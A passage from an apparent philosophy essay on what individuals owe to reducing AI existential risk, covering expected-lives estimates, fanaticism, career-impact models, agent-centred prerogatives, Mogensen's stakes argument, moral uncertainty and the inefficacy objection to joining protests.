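Halving this century's risk gains half a century's worth of value, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but the people saved will probably die out soon afterwards, and these two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only one century's worth of value.

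Thorstad then makes the model's assumptions more favorable to reducing risk. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If instead an action cut the risk by a tenth in every future century, it would be worth five-ninths as much. Thorstad also accounts for other dangers. He takes a published estimate that spending on biosecurity buys a year of life for $18 to $50, and adds an overall extinction risk of 20 percent per century. The price rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because people who escape a pandemic may die out from something else. The same applies to people who escape an AI catastrophe.

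The large numbers return under the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent afterwards. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01 percent, the cut is worth 160. But if the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries instead of two, the cut is worth a tenth of a century with either later risk.

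The table shows how many expected lives a one-in-a-billion cut in risk is worth under these assumptions. The last three rows apply Thorstad's formulas to a population of 8 billion, with each person living for a century.

| What the sum assumes | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| only the 8 billion people now alive count | 8 |
| 10¹⁴ future lives, the lowest figure of Greaves and MacAskill | 100,000 |
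| 10¹⁶ future lives, Bostrom's figure | 10 million |
| 10²⁴ future lives, the main figure of Greaves and MacAskill | 10¹⁵ |
| 20% risk in every century | 40 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 6,400 |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.01% | 64,000 |

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect that humanity will be safer in the future and finds none of them sufficient. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how this would make the risk hundreds of times lower. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as some do on the environment, but in the economic model behind this hope the danger comes from rising consumption, whereas people who fear AI think it comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a superintelligence able to take over the Earth could presumably take over a colony on Mars too.

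He sets aside a fourth reason, that AI itself might end the danger by managing every other risk, though it is the most important of the four for this topic. Estimates of expected lives can stay very large if well-behaved superintelligence would make humanity safe for good, but not if it would produce a stream of further dangerous inventions. Nobody has much evidence either way, so the large estimates are a poor basis for telling the engineer that he must change his life for the sake of 10¹⁶ people.

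Thorstad concludes that if the risk is high and will stay high, consequentialists may do more good by helping people now alive, for instance by relieving poverty, than by protecting a future that will probably be short. Their view would then face only the old objection that it demands too much of people on behalf of the poor, not the stronger objection that Mogensen raised. But Thorstad's result does not change the first row of the table, and he accepts that some efforts to reduce existential risk might be worthwhile for the benefit of the living alone.

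### Very small probabilities

If safety does come and the future is vast, tiny chances of securing it begin to outweigh everything else. Mogensen reports a calculation by Bostrom that gives a 1 percent chance to a future of space settlement and digital minds. On that assumption, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 billion times as much as saving a billion lives. An act-consequentialist would have to let a billion people die for a reduction in risk too small to detect, a kind of conclusion that philosophers call fanatical.

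The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is to avoid favoring tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Suppose a woman is certain of one more year of happy life. She can trade it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, but she will die at once if she loses. She can then keep trading, each time for ten times as many years at 99.9 percent of the previous probability. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die today.

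She has three options, each with an unattractive consequence. If she accepts every swap, she is reckless. If she refuses one, she turns down a vastly greater prize because of a tiny drop in probability, and would do so however large the prize was. If she says that each swap is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first, she must deny that a chain of improvements always ends in something better than its starting point.

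Defenders of expected value accept recklessness and argue that the alternatives are worse. A rule that people may ignore any chance below one in a million, for example, makes their duties depend on how they divide up the work. Each of the 100 million donors could ignore the one-in-10-billion effect of her gift, although together the gifts save 80 million lives in expectation. This is a good objection to simple cut-offs, but it does not show that the woman should accept the fifty-thousandth swap.

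The problem is much milder for anyone who counts only living people. There are 8 billion of them, so a chance of less than one in 8 billion of saving them all is worth less than one life. The nurse would never have to leave a child to drown in a pond for a chance that small. But it would still be hard for her to find out whether her gift changes the risk by one in 10 billion, a thousand times that, or not at all.

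### What a career or a grant does to the risk

Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They contrast it with the search for asteroids. By 2012, a NASA survey costing $71 million had found more than 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Using the known frequency of impacts and some cautious guesses, they estimate that each $100 spent lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 in 10¹⁶. At that rate, saving one person now alive cost about $25 million, so nearly all the value they find in the survey comes from future generations. Nobody can work out a similar figure for AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* lists ways of estimating what grants to reduce existential risk achieve, and rates randomised trials as impossible.

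A few people have tried to estimate how much one more career in AI safety would reduce the risk. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, measures risk in "microdooms". One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or about 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. In the simplest calculation, the field grows from 350 people to 10,000 and this lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, so each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. A version in which early recruits achieve more gives 49. The post calls its models "extremely naive", which is fair, because it assumes the 10-point reduction instead of deriving it from anything researchers have done.

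A first-year university student reached a far lower figure in 2026. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the student was choosing between safety research and starting a business to give money away. The model takes these steps:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 percent.
2. Each doubling of all research effort so far cuts that chance by 5 percent of its value.
3. A new graduate contributes 1.7 years of average research before very advanced AI arrives, out of a total of about 15,000.
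4. Only 30 percent of this counts, because someone else might have done the rest.
5. About 90 billion present and future people are at stake.

The result is as good as saving 3,400 lives by giving $13.6 million to charities that save a life for every $4,000. That implies a cut in risk of about four in 100 million, and about 300 of those saved would be people alive today. In the microdoom models, the number of people alive today who would be saved is 80,000 to 390,000.

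The student says nobody has measured the crucial 5 percent and adds, "I'll have to make it up". The figure resembles a guess of 5 to 10 percent in a reader's comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*. The first input, 0.75 percent, was wrong. The student had attributed it to a forecasting group called Samotsvety, whose estimate was 25 percent. After a member of the group pointed this out, the student endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Using 25 percent would make the answer about 33 times as high.

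These estimates help to show which assumptions matter, and they show that a career could save many people even if the risk is below 1 percent. But they cannot establish that the engineer himself would save 300 people, or 300,000. The true figure could be close to zero if he turned out to be mediocre at research or if a better candidate would have taken his place, and it could also be negative.

### Work that might make things worse

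Readers of the student's post thought its greatest omission was the possibility that safety research does harm. One believes much past research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Another said that even worthless research is harmful, since it takes up attention and gives false hope. These are opinions, but the first mechanism is plausible, because a method for making a chatbot follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also a better product.

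An expected-value estimate can include the chance that research raises the risk. The student suggested a 90 percent chance that each doubling of research lowers the risk by 10 percent of its value, and a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 8 percent. With chances of 60 and 40 percent it falls to 2 percent, and with even chances it is zero. So the duty weakens gradually as the chance of harm approaches the chance of benefit. If harm is more likely than benefit, an act-consequentialist would tell the engineer to stay in payment systems. The reader who thought past research harmful advises people not to enter the field until they can explain why that research did harm and how they would avoid doing the same.

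Efforts to slow AI down raise a different worry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it now instead of never lengthens the average life when

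(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. As Bostrom observes, few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying now. The choice between now and never is also artificial, because waiting can make AI safer. When he allows for this, the best delay is usually between nothing and a few years, though it is longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice in the model is never to go ahead. In many versions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, while researchers test the real system.

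In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, the reverse of his approach in 2013. In a reply to readers, he said he would not argue that this stance is correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view. Critics still read the paper as a case for rushing. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he is 65, finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

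Barnett wants faster development. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during that decade. Bostrom's figure for daily deaths gives a lower total of 620 million. Both totals far exceed the 80 million expected lives saved by cutting the risk by one point. Barnett also thinks that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, since cars and aeroplanes became safer through use. The comparison is weak for an accident that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

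The same figures give a rough test for anyone who campaigns for a pause. A year's delay means about 62 million deaths, so it must lower the risk by at least 0.8 of a percentage point to save lives on balance. If the nurse's letters lowered the risk by one in a billion, they would save eight lives in expectation, but delaying AI by more than four seconds would outweigh that, because about two people die every second. This test is as favourable to speed as possible, because it assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived and gives no weight to future generations. In practice, new treatments would take years to reach most patients. For anyone who accepts the estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, the deaths caused by delay are negligible by comparison, which is why Barnett has to argue that an AI takeover would not leave the future empty.

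Technical research can avoid this difficulty. In most of Bostrom's models, when safety improves very quickly, the best launch date comes sooner. If the engineer found a method that made AI safer without delaying it, he would help both the people who fear the technology and the people waiting for its cures.

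## How far people may favour their own lives

The argument from expected lives assumes that people must count everyone's interests equally. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler dropped that assumption but kept much of consequentialism. In his theory, people have an agent-centred prerogative, which permits them to give their own interests more weight than an impartial count would. The engineer could then keep a job he likes even if safety research would do somewhat more good. He could also change jobs, because the prerogative doesn't require him to favour himself.

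According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scheffler would let people favour their own lives because they naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to those projects' importance to the world, and an adequate morality should reflect this. Others argue that a woman's body, time and savings would hardly be her own if she had to give them up whenever a stranger would gain slightly more than she lost. Kagan would ask whether such arguments support the permission to favour oneself or only restate it. Even someone who accepts them has to decide how much extra weight people may give their own interests.

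### A formula for the prerogative

Mogensen expresses the idea as a formula. Morality requires an act only if no alternative has a higher value of

own well-being + (1/*k*) × everyone else's well-being,

where *k* is a number greater than 1. If *k* is 10, people may count their own well-being ten times as heavily as a stranger's. Now let the well-being in one whole life equal 1. If an act would save *n* lives in expectation and cost the agent a fraction *c* of her life's well-being, she may refuse whenever *k* is greater than *n*/*c*.

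Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 8 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. Someone may refuse to die for this if *k* is above 8, but she may refuse to give up a tenth of her life's well-being only if *k* is above 80. With a *k* of 10, she would not have to die, but she would have to accept any loss of up to four-fifths of her life's well-being. So a prerogative that sounds generous can still leave people with very heavy duties.

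One way to judge whether 80 is too selfish is to work out what it implies about rescuing a single stranger. Someone who expects to live 80 years, all equally good, would have to give up at most one year to save the stranger's life. Many people would accept that. The table shows the same test for other estimates mentioned earlier.

| What the effort achieves | Expected lives saved | *k* above which one may refuse to give up a tenth of one's well-being | Most that the same *k* makes one give up to save one stranger |
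|---|---|---|---|
| the nurse's $6,000, if 100 million such gifts cut the risk by one percentage point | 0.8 | 8 | 10 years |
| a one-in-a-billion cut in risk | 8 | 80 | 1 year |
| a career, in the university student's model | 300 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| a career, in the least optimistic microdoom model | 80,000 | 800,000 | 53 minutes |
| a one-in-a-billion cut, counting 10¹⁶ future lives | 10 million | 100 million | 25 seconds |

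If changing career would save 300 people and reduce the engineer's well-being by a tenth, he could justify refusing only by giving his own interests so much weight that he could also let a child drown rather than lose two weeks of his life. Most people would reject that weight and conclude that he ought to change career. But if he would probably be mediocre at research, he might save only one person in expectation, and a weight *k* just above 10 would excuse him. Whether he has a duty to change career is therefore as uncertain as the estimate of how many people he would save, and the two career models in the table differ by a factor of more than 250.

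Some philosophers think the extra weight people may give their own interests should grow with the size of the loss they face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people might have to accept a headache if others would gain five times as much, but could refuse to lose their legs or their life unless others would gain twenty or thirty times as much. On those figures, a person would have to accept a headache to cut the risk by one in a billion, but would not have to die for it.

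Loss of freedom may count too, not just loss of well-being. Seana Shiffrin and Theron Pummer think people have a special permission to decide the main course of their own lives. The engineer might then be permitted to stay in payment systems even if he would be just as happy in safety research, as long as moving would do only a little more good.

### When future lives count

The last row of the table leads to Mogensen's dilemma. Suppose a woman could lower the risk of extinction by slightly more than a millionth of one percentage point, but only by giving up her life. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, she would save just over 100 million people in expectation. She may refuse under the prerogative only if it lets her value her own life more than 100 million times as much as a stranger's.

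On Bostrom's larger estimate of the future, *k* would have to exceed 10²⁰ to excuse her from dying to reduce the risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. But with a *k* that large, she would not have to run a risk of death greater than *n*/*k* to save *n* people for certain. For all 8 billion people alive, this limit is about one in 12 billion, which is much less than the risk of driving to the supermarket, so she could let humanity die rather than make that drive. A smaller *k* avoids this result, but then she must be ready to die for a reduction in risk that nobody could detect.

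The supermarket case tests *k* by the duties it yields. It therefore still applies if, as one might argue, no value of *k* is absurd in itself and a value is reasonable if it yields reasonable duties.

Doubting that the future will be so large does not help much either. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) argues that people who are very unsure about the future should keep the possibility of enormous stakes in their calculations, since even a small chance of them matters. Suppose the nurse thinks the figure of 10¹⁶ future lives has only a 1 percent chance of being right. By her estimate, cutting the risk by one in a billion would still save about 100,000 lives in expectation, and she would need a *k* of a million to refuse to give up a tenth of her well-being for it. To escape the dilemma, she needs a limit on sacrifice that does not depend on a ratio, or a reason why future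 lives do not create the same duties as present ones.

### Limits on sacrifice that do not depend on a ratio

Economists met the same difficulty in the model that requires each generation to save 97.5 percent of its output. Many responded by discounting, giving people's well-being less weight the later they live. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, sparing one living person a one-in-a-million risk of death counts for about as much as preventing 4 × 10¹⁵ deaths 5,000 years from now. Discounting avoids the demand for extreme saving by giving almost no weight to people in the distant future, just as a large *k* gives almost no weight to anyone except the agent.

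Derek Parfit thought it more reasonable to limit the sacrifice itself. A generation could admit that further saving would do more good and still say that it had given enough. In the saving model, this is better than adjusting the weights because the sacrifice demanded depends on the productivity of capital and the number of generations. Both can grow without limit, so any fixed weight will eventually be too small.

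The simplest limit of this kind is a cap on the total sacrifice each person has to make over a lifetime. This fits Cullity's proposal to judge sacrifices together instead of one at a time. If nobody has to lose more than a tenth of their life's well-being, that limit stays the same whether 8 lives or 10²⁴ are at stake. A cap on lost well-being can also require far more money from the rich than from the poor. Giving $6,000 every year might take the nurse to her limit, while the shareholder could give away $45 million and still be far from his.

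The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a cap on total sacrifice would let a person who had reached it refuse to spend one more dollar to save a drowning child. Pummer instead lets the permission to refuse grow stronger as a person's sacrifices add up. A constant ratio of others' gain to the person's loss can't do this, because if each of a hundred acts helps others ten times as much as it sets the person back, so do all hundred together. If the required ratio rises, people can eventually stop making large sacrifices but still have to make tiny ones.

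The permission might also weaken for someone who has wrongly refused to help many times before. A shareholder who had spent twenty years ignoring easy chances to save lives might now owe more than one who had always been generous. Even so, hardly anyone thinks past selfishness could oblige a man to die to save two strangers.

A cap must also have exceptions for very high stakes. If a woman who had already given her share could certainly save humanity by losing a finger, hardly anyone would say she may refuse. But if any large enough expected benefit could override the cap, it would offer little protection, because even a tiny probability multiplied by 10¹⁶ is large. A workable cap would make an exception when a person is likely to prevent the disaster, but not when her expected contribution is large only because a tiny probability is multiplied by a huge number. It is hard to say how high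 the probability must be to count as "likely", but the nurse's one-in-10-billion effect is clearly too small.

Satisficing theories require people only to do enough good. "Enough" might mean that the world is in reasonably good condition, or that a person has achieved some share, such as two-thirds, of the most good she could. A world with a 10 percent chance of extinction is hardly in good condition, so only the two-thirds test could limit what people must do about that risk. But this test ignores how much a person must sacrifice. Someone who could save six people by dying would have to save at least four, even if that also meant dying. Someone who could save all six by pressing one button would be allowed to press another that saved only four, even with no reason to prefer it.

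### Hooker's rules

According to Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, an act is right if it is permitted by the moral rules that would have the best results if about 90 percent of people took them to heart. The burdens of teaching a rule count against it, and a rule requiring people to give away nearly everything would be very hard to teach and widely disobeyed. Hooker therefore expects the best rules to require significant help to people in need, but with the sacrifice measured by its total over a lifetime.

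His code also includes a rule to prevent disaster, even when that means breaking another rule. AI risk shows why he needs it. If 90 percent of people had good rules about dangerous technology, few companies would take reckless risks and the nurse would have little to prevent. But many people have no such rules, and without the disaster rule, a code designed for better conditions could leave everyone doing nothing as a catastrophe approaches.

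If the disaster rule covered every act that lowers the chance of disaster by any amount, it could bring back all the demands that the code was meant to limit. Hooker's own test gives a reason to interpret the rule more narrowly. When nearly everyone follows a rule, small contributions add up, so the best rule might require a modest effort from each person and much more only from people whose action would probably decide the outcome. The researcher might be one of those people if she alone knew that a safety test had been faked.

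Nobody has shown, however, that the mild rule would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a strict rule obeyed 30 percent of the time might do more good than a mild one obeyed 80 percent of the time. There is even less evidence about this for AI than for famine relief, and the best rule may depend on what share of people is assumed to accept it.

### Whether high stakes override every limit

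Greaves and MacAskill argue that the size of the future gives people a duty to try to improve it. That inference depends on what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle. In the form he examines, the principle holds that when enough value is at stake, prerogatives and constraints tend to be insignificant by comparison, so people ought to do whatever is best. A prerogative is a permission to give one's own interests extra weight, and a constraint is a moral limit on the means one may use, even for a better result.

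The version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* is weaker. As Wilkinson points out, it requires people to choose something close to the best option only when the stakes are very high, no serious constraint applies and the personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. The shareholder's case meets these conditions, but the nurse's may not. This version sets no threshold at which a sacrifice stops being minor.

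Mogensen argues against the stronger version with an example from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think he ought to be rescued no matter how many viewers are watching. But with enough viewers, their combined enjoyment would arguably be worth more than his relief. If both claims are true, the best outcome can be better than the alternative by any amount and still not be the one people ought to bring about.

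Someone might try to show that Jones should be left there by comparing him with a larger group in slightly less pain, then with a still larger group in less pain again, and so on down to the viewers. The chain works for "better than": if each outcome is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Mogensen denies that "ought" works this way. Suppose a train is about to kill five people, and consider three options:

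1. Divert it so that it kills one person instead.
2. Let it kill the five.
3. Push that one person into its path, which stops the train but leaves her with a life barely worth living.

Many people who accept constraints hold that one ought to choose option 1 over option 2, and option 2 over option 3. But one need not choose option 1 over option 3, because the person would rather be badly injured than killed and nobody else is worse off.

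The case of Jones refutes only the general principle, because extinction, unlike an interrupted football match, is not trivial. Mogensen's argument about the far future relies on the non-identity problem. If Hiroko conceives a child now, the child will be born blind. If she waits a year for an infection to clear, she will have a different child who can see. The example assumes that blindness makes a life go less well, though still well worth living. Most people think she ought to wait. Mogensen accepts that waiting would be better but doubts that it is obligatory. If her only choice were between the blind child and no child, she would be permitted to have the child. If it were between the sighted child and no child, she would be permitted to have none. He finds no good explanation of why it should then be wrong to have the blind child instead of the sighted one. If she may choose this way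 once, she may do so every time the choice recurs, so the total value at stake can grow without limit.

His explanation is that reasons have two kinds of strength. Justifying strength is the power to make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength is the power to make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Saving a life at great personal risk justifies breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch. But a man who would rather stay at home playing video games does not have to take that risk, although he would have to give up the games to keep his promise. Mogensen suggests that the prospect of creating happy lives has only justifying strength. It could justify the engineer in breaking a promise to his employer in order to work on AI safety, but it could not oblige him to.

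If this is right, the nurse can work out what she owes by counting only living people, and the 10¹⁶ future lives add nothing to it. Mogensen would make an exception for lives of misery, since most people think there is a duty not to create them. People would therefore still have a duty to prevent an AI-run future full of suffering minds. But suppose someone could ensure that humanity had another billion happy years by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything or affecting anyone now alive. If happy lives never have requiring strength, she would have no duty to press it, which is hard to accept.

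In *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, Richard Chappell uses a rescue that requires no sacrifice to argue against a related view, Charlotte Unruh's claim that people have wide latitude about whom to help. A person is drowning, and an onlooker has a finger on a button that will send a robot lifeguard. Chappell thinks a commitment to promoting music instead would be an indecent reason not to press it. Some people would allow the onlooker to press a second button that supports the arts, but in his view prerogatives depend on the stakes, so that permission disappears if the lifeguard button would prevent a genocide.

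Chappell adds that good people want to know what they have most reason to do, not only the least that morality requires of them. Mogensen's argument does not answer the first question. If the shareholder decides to give away far more than he owes, the interests of future people may still be a good reason to fund AI safety instead of a museum.

### Why the stakes do not license harm

A person is allowed to sacrifice herself for others, but not to sacrifice someone else. Daniel Muñoz explains both facts by appealing to people's rights. Kaczmarek and Lloyd, in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, illustrate his theory with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone stops it by putting her legs in its path. She may refuse because she has a right over her own body. She may also go ahead, because choosing to do so waives that right. But she cannot waive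 a bystander's right for him, so she may not push him in front of the trolley without his consent.

The same reasoning applies to money and time. The engineer may spend his savings on retraining but may not embezzle from his employer to pay for it. The nurse may give up her own pleasures, but she can't waive her children's claims as freely as her own.

Many philosophers who accept constraints also think extreme stakes can override them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that forbids killing an innocent person unless this would save at least 100 others. Some would lower the number to 90 if the killer were among those saved, while others think her personal stake makes no difference. If 100 expected lives were enough, then counting only people alive today, any killing that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 80 million would be permissible. Counting 10¹⁶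 future lives, a reduction of one in 100 trillion would be enough, so the constraint would protect nobody.

Anyone who accepts such thresholds should therefore require that the killing would clearly and directly prevent the deaths. Attacking an AI researcher or sabotaging a laboratory does not meet that condition. The company can hire a replacement, its competitors can continue, and the attack may turn the public against people who work on AI safety. Disclosing secret information about a dangerous system is different, because it may break a promise without injuring anyone.

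### Whether a small credence should govern a life

Few people are certain how much morality demands. The nurse might be 90 percent confident that she may keep her holiday money and 10 percent confident in Singer's strong principle. Some philosophers think she should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts and maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, she multiplies the strength of the reasons for it under each theory by her confidence in that theory, then adds the results. She should choose the option with the highest total. On this approach, if keeping the money is very wrong under Singer's principle and the options are nearly equal under the other view, she should give it away.

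Kaczmarek and Lloyd object that this method eliminates permissions, because it always selects a single option unless two tie, even for a person who is nearly sure that she is free to choose. They propose keeping separate totals for justifying and requiring strength, and counting an option as appropriate if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative.

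They return to the woman who could stop the trolley with her legs. Suppose she is equally confident in Singer's theory and in a theory that lets her refuse unless more than about ten people would die. The permissive theory gives refusing a justifying strength of 10 and Singer's gives it ½, for an average of 5.25. Saving five people has a requiring strength of only 5 on both theories, so she may refuse. If eight people are on the track, the requiring strength is 8 and she must save them. If she is instead 90 percent confident in the permissive theory, the average for refusing rises to 9.05 and she may refuse to save the eight. So a small credence in a demanding theory makes her less free to refuse, but she may still refuse in some cases.

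Kaczmarek and Lloyd discuss a person deciding whether to spend $500 on a television or give it to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. The philosopher Christian Tarsney argued that the person should donate, because donating is certainly permissible, while buying the television might be wrong. Using their own method, Kaczmarek and Lloyd conclude that the person may buy the television, although donating would be better.

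However, the method still lets a theory that someone thinks very unlikely decide what she must do, if the theory assigns enough value to an option. Kaczmarek and Lloyd give an example in which someone is 99.9 percent sure that an option is very bad, with a score of −100, but has 0.1 percent confidence in a theory that scores it at 1,000,000. The expected score is about 900, so she must choose it over an option that both theories score at 10. In the same way, a 1 percent credence in a theory that counts 10¹⁶ future lives would outweigh the nurse's other moral beliefs. They reply that some alternative methods would make people's choices depend on how much value existed in ancient Egypt.

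The same arithmetic can justify recklessness. In another of their examples, a person is certain that she has strong reasons against an option, but she has 0.1 percent confidence in a theory that gives an immense justification for it. Their method makes that option appropriate, though they add that it is much the worse choice. An AI company could use this reasoning to build a dangerous system on the slim chance that a galaxy of happy digital minds would justify the risk. The method is a poor guide when theories assign such different stakes, because it can require the nurse to give up everything and also permit the company to go ahead.

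The sums also need a common scale for the strength of obligations. We can say that the duty to give is stronger if Singer is right than if he is wrong, but nobody knows how many units of common-sense obligation equal one unit of his. Kaczmarek and Lloyd admit that their method needs such comparisons. Harman (2015) rejects the whole approach, denying that a person's moral uncertainty determines how she should act. On her view, if the nurse is in fact permitted to keep the money, having doubts does not make keeping it wrong.

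Moral doubt can still matter in ordinary decisions. If the nurse thinks there is a 10 percent chance that ignoring AI risk is seriously wrong, she has good reason to spend an evening finding out whether a letter to her representative would help, but much weaker reason to empty her children's savings account.

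## Whether one contribution matters when the outcome depends on many

After an evening of reading, the nurse may decide that her letter would change nothing. A legislator who has received 4,000 letters about AI will hardly act differently after the 4,001st. The same seems true of one more vote, one more marcher, one cancelled subscription or one more signature on a petition. Philosophers call this line of thought the inefficacy argument:

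1. People have a duty to contribute to a joint effort only if their contribution would improve the outcome.
2. When an outcome depends on thousands or millions of people, it will be the same whether or not any one of them contributes.
3. So no one has a duty to contribute.

If everyone reasoned that their own contribution makes no difference, efforts that could save many lives would never start. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. Taking one extra fish seems to make no difference to the stock, so each villager takes one. The stock collapses and everyone suffers. Kagan thinks such cases should trouble consequentialists more than most objections do. Taking the extra fish seems wrong because of what happens when everyone does it, yet no single catch seems to have a bad result that a consequentialist could condemn.

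### The chance of tipping the balance

Kagan rejects the second step of the argument because he thinks it confuses a contribution that will probably make no difference with one that cannot make any. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect his orders, but every 25th sale prompts him to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many he has sold has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. In expectation, her purchase makes one more chicken suffer.

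The general case works the same way. Suppose *n* people each do something that benefits them by *g* in total, and one of them, nobody knows which, triggers a harm of size *B*. The expected value of one person's act is

(1/*n*)(*g*/*n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*g*/*n*) = (*g* − *B*)/*n*.

This is negative whenever the total harm is greater than the total benefit, no matter how many people take part.

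Now suppose that a large enough protest would persuade governments to adopt rules that cut the risk of everyone dying by one percentage point, which would save 80 million lives in expectation. Nobody knows how many protesters that would take, but every number from one to a million is equally likely. Anyone who joins then has a one-in-a-million chance of being the person who brings the crowd up to the required size, so joining saves 80 lives in expectation. This figure stays the same however many others join, as long as there are fewer than a million of them. If marching would take the nurse four hours, refusing would be like refusing to spend three minutes saving one stranger.

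Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, objected that ignoring chances this small would leave people with no reason to vote or join any other very large effort.

Dividing 80 million lives among a million protesters also gives 80 each, but Kagan warns against crediting people with a share of what a group achieves. If five people together save 25 lives when four could have done it, each person's share is five lives. Yet the fifth would do more good by leaving to save one other person who would otherwise die. Gesang similarly points out in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics* that assigning people a share of the harm from climate change in proportion to their emissions ignores how probable it is that their emissions have any effect. An equal share matches an expected effect only under special assumptions, such as evenly spread thresholds.

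### When the threshold is far away

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that those assumptions are usually false. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. His neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. A customer who knows this should expect her purchase to have practically no effect on production, because it would make a difference only if sales came to exactly 18,001, which they almost certainly won't. She should base that estimate on how far sales are likely to be from the point at which Richard would print more, not on the average effect of all the purchases.

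The same reasoning can be applied to the protest. Suppose now that everyone knows it would take 500,000 marchers to persuade the government. Organisers can forecast turnout fairly well, with about a two-in-three chance that the true number will be within 20,000 of their forecast. If turnout follows a bell curve with a standard deviation σ of 20,000, and the forecast is *d* people away from the threshold, the chance that one more marcher tips the balance is approximately

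(1/(σ√(2π))) × e^(−*d*²/(2σ²)).

| Forecast turnout | Chance that one more marcher tips the balance | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1,600 |
| 460,000 | 1 in 370,000 | 220 |
| 440,000 | 1 in 4.5 million | 18 |
| 420,000 | 1 in 150 million | 0.5 |
| 400,000 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.006 |
| 300,000 | less than 1 in 10²⁶ | practically none |

If the forecast turnout is near the threshold, a marcher achieves 20 times as much as in the original calculation. If it is 200,000 below the threshold, she achieves almost nothing. She is equally unlikely to matter if it is 200,000 above, because the protest will succeed without her.

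With so many lives at stake, however, marching becomes pointless only when the crowd is far from the threshold. Four hours is about one part in 175,000 of an eighty-year life. On the figures in the table, someone who counted everyone's interests equally would still march to save an expected 0.006 of a life, unless she could do more good elsewhere. She would stay at home only if the forecast turnout were more than about 125,000 short of the threshold.

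*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a post on a philosophy blog, offers a reply on behalf of consequentialists. If one person's choice has no effect because the system has so much slack, the choices of any group that could realistically form may have no effect either. If so, the group has no duty to act, and what consequentialism asks of individuals doesn't conflict with what it asks of them together. This reply works if nobody could assemble a large enough group, but not if 200,000 more people could easily march and don't. Together they would save 80 million lives in expectation, but each can truthfully say that her own presence would achieve practically nothing.

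Budolfson's objection depends on knowing roughly where the threshold is. Richard has years of sales records, but nobody has comparable records of what makes governments regulate AI. Suppose the nurse is 90 percent sure that no protest of up to a million people would work, and divides the other 10 percent evenly among all thresholds up to a million. Her expected contribution falls from 80 lives to 8, which is still a lot for an afternoon. But not knowing the threshold doesn't justify assuming that all thresholds are equally likely, or that governments would know how to cut the risk by a whole percentage point. The estimate of 80 lives shows that a tiny chance can be worth taking, but a real march may not offer that chance.

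### Helping without making the difference

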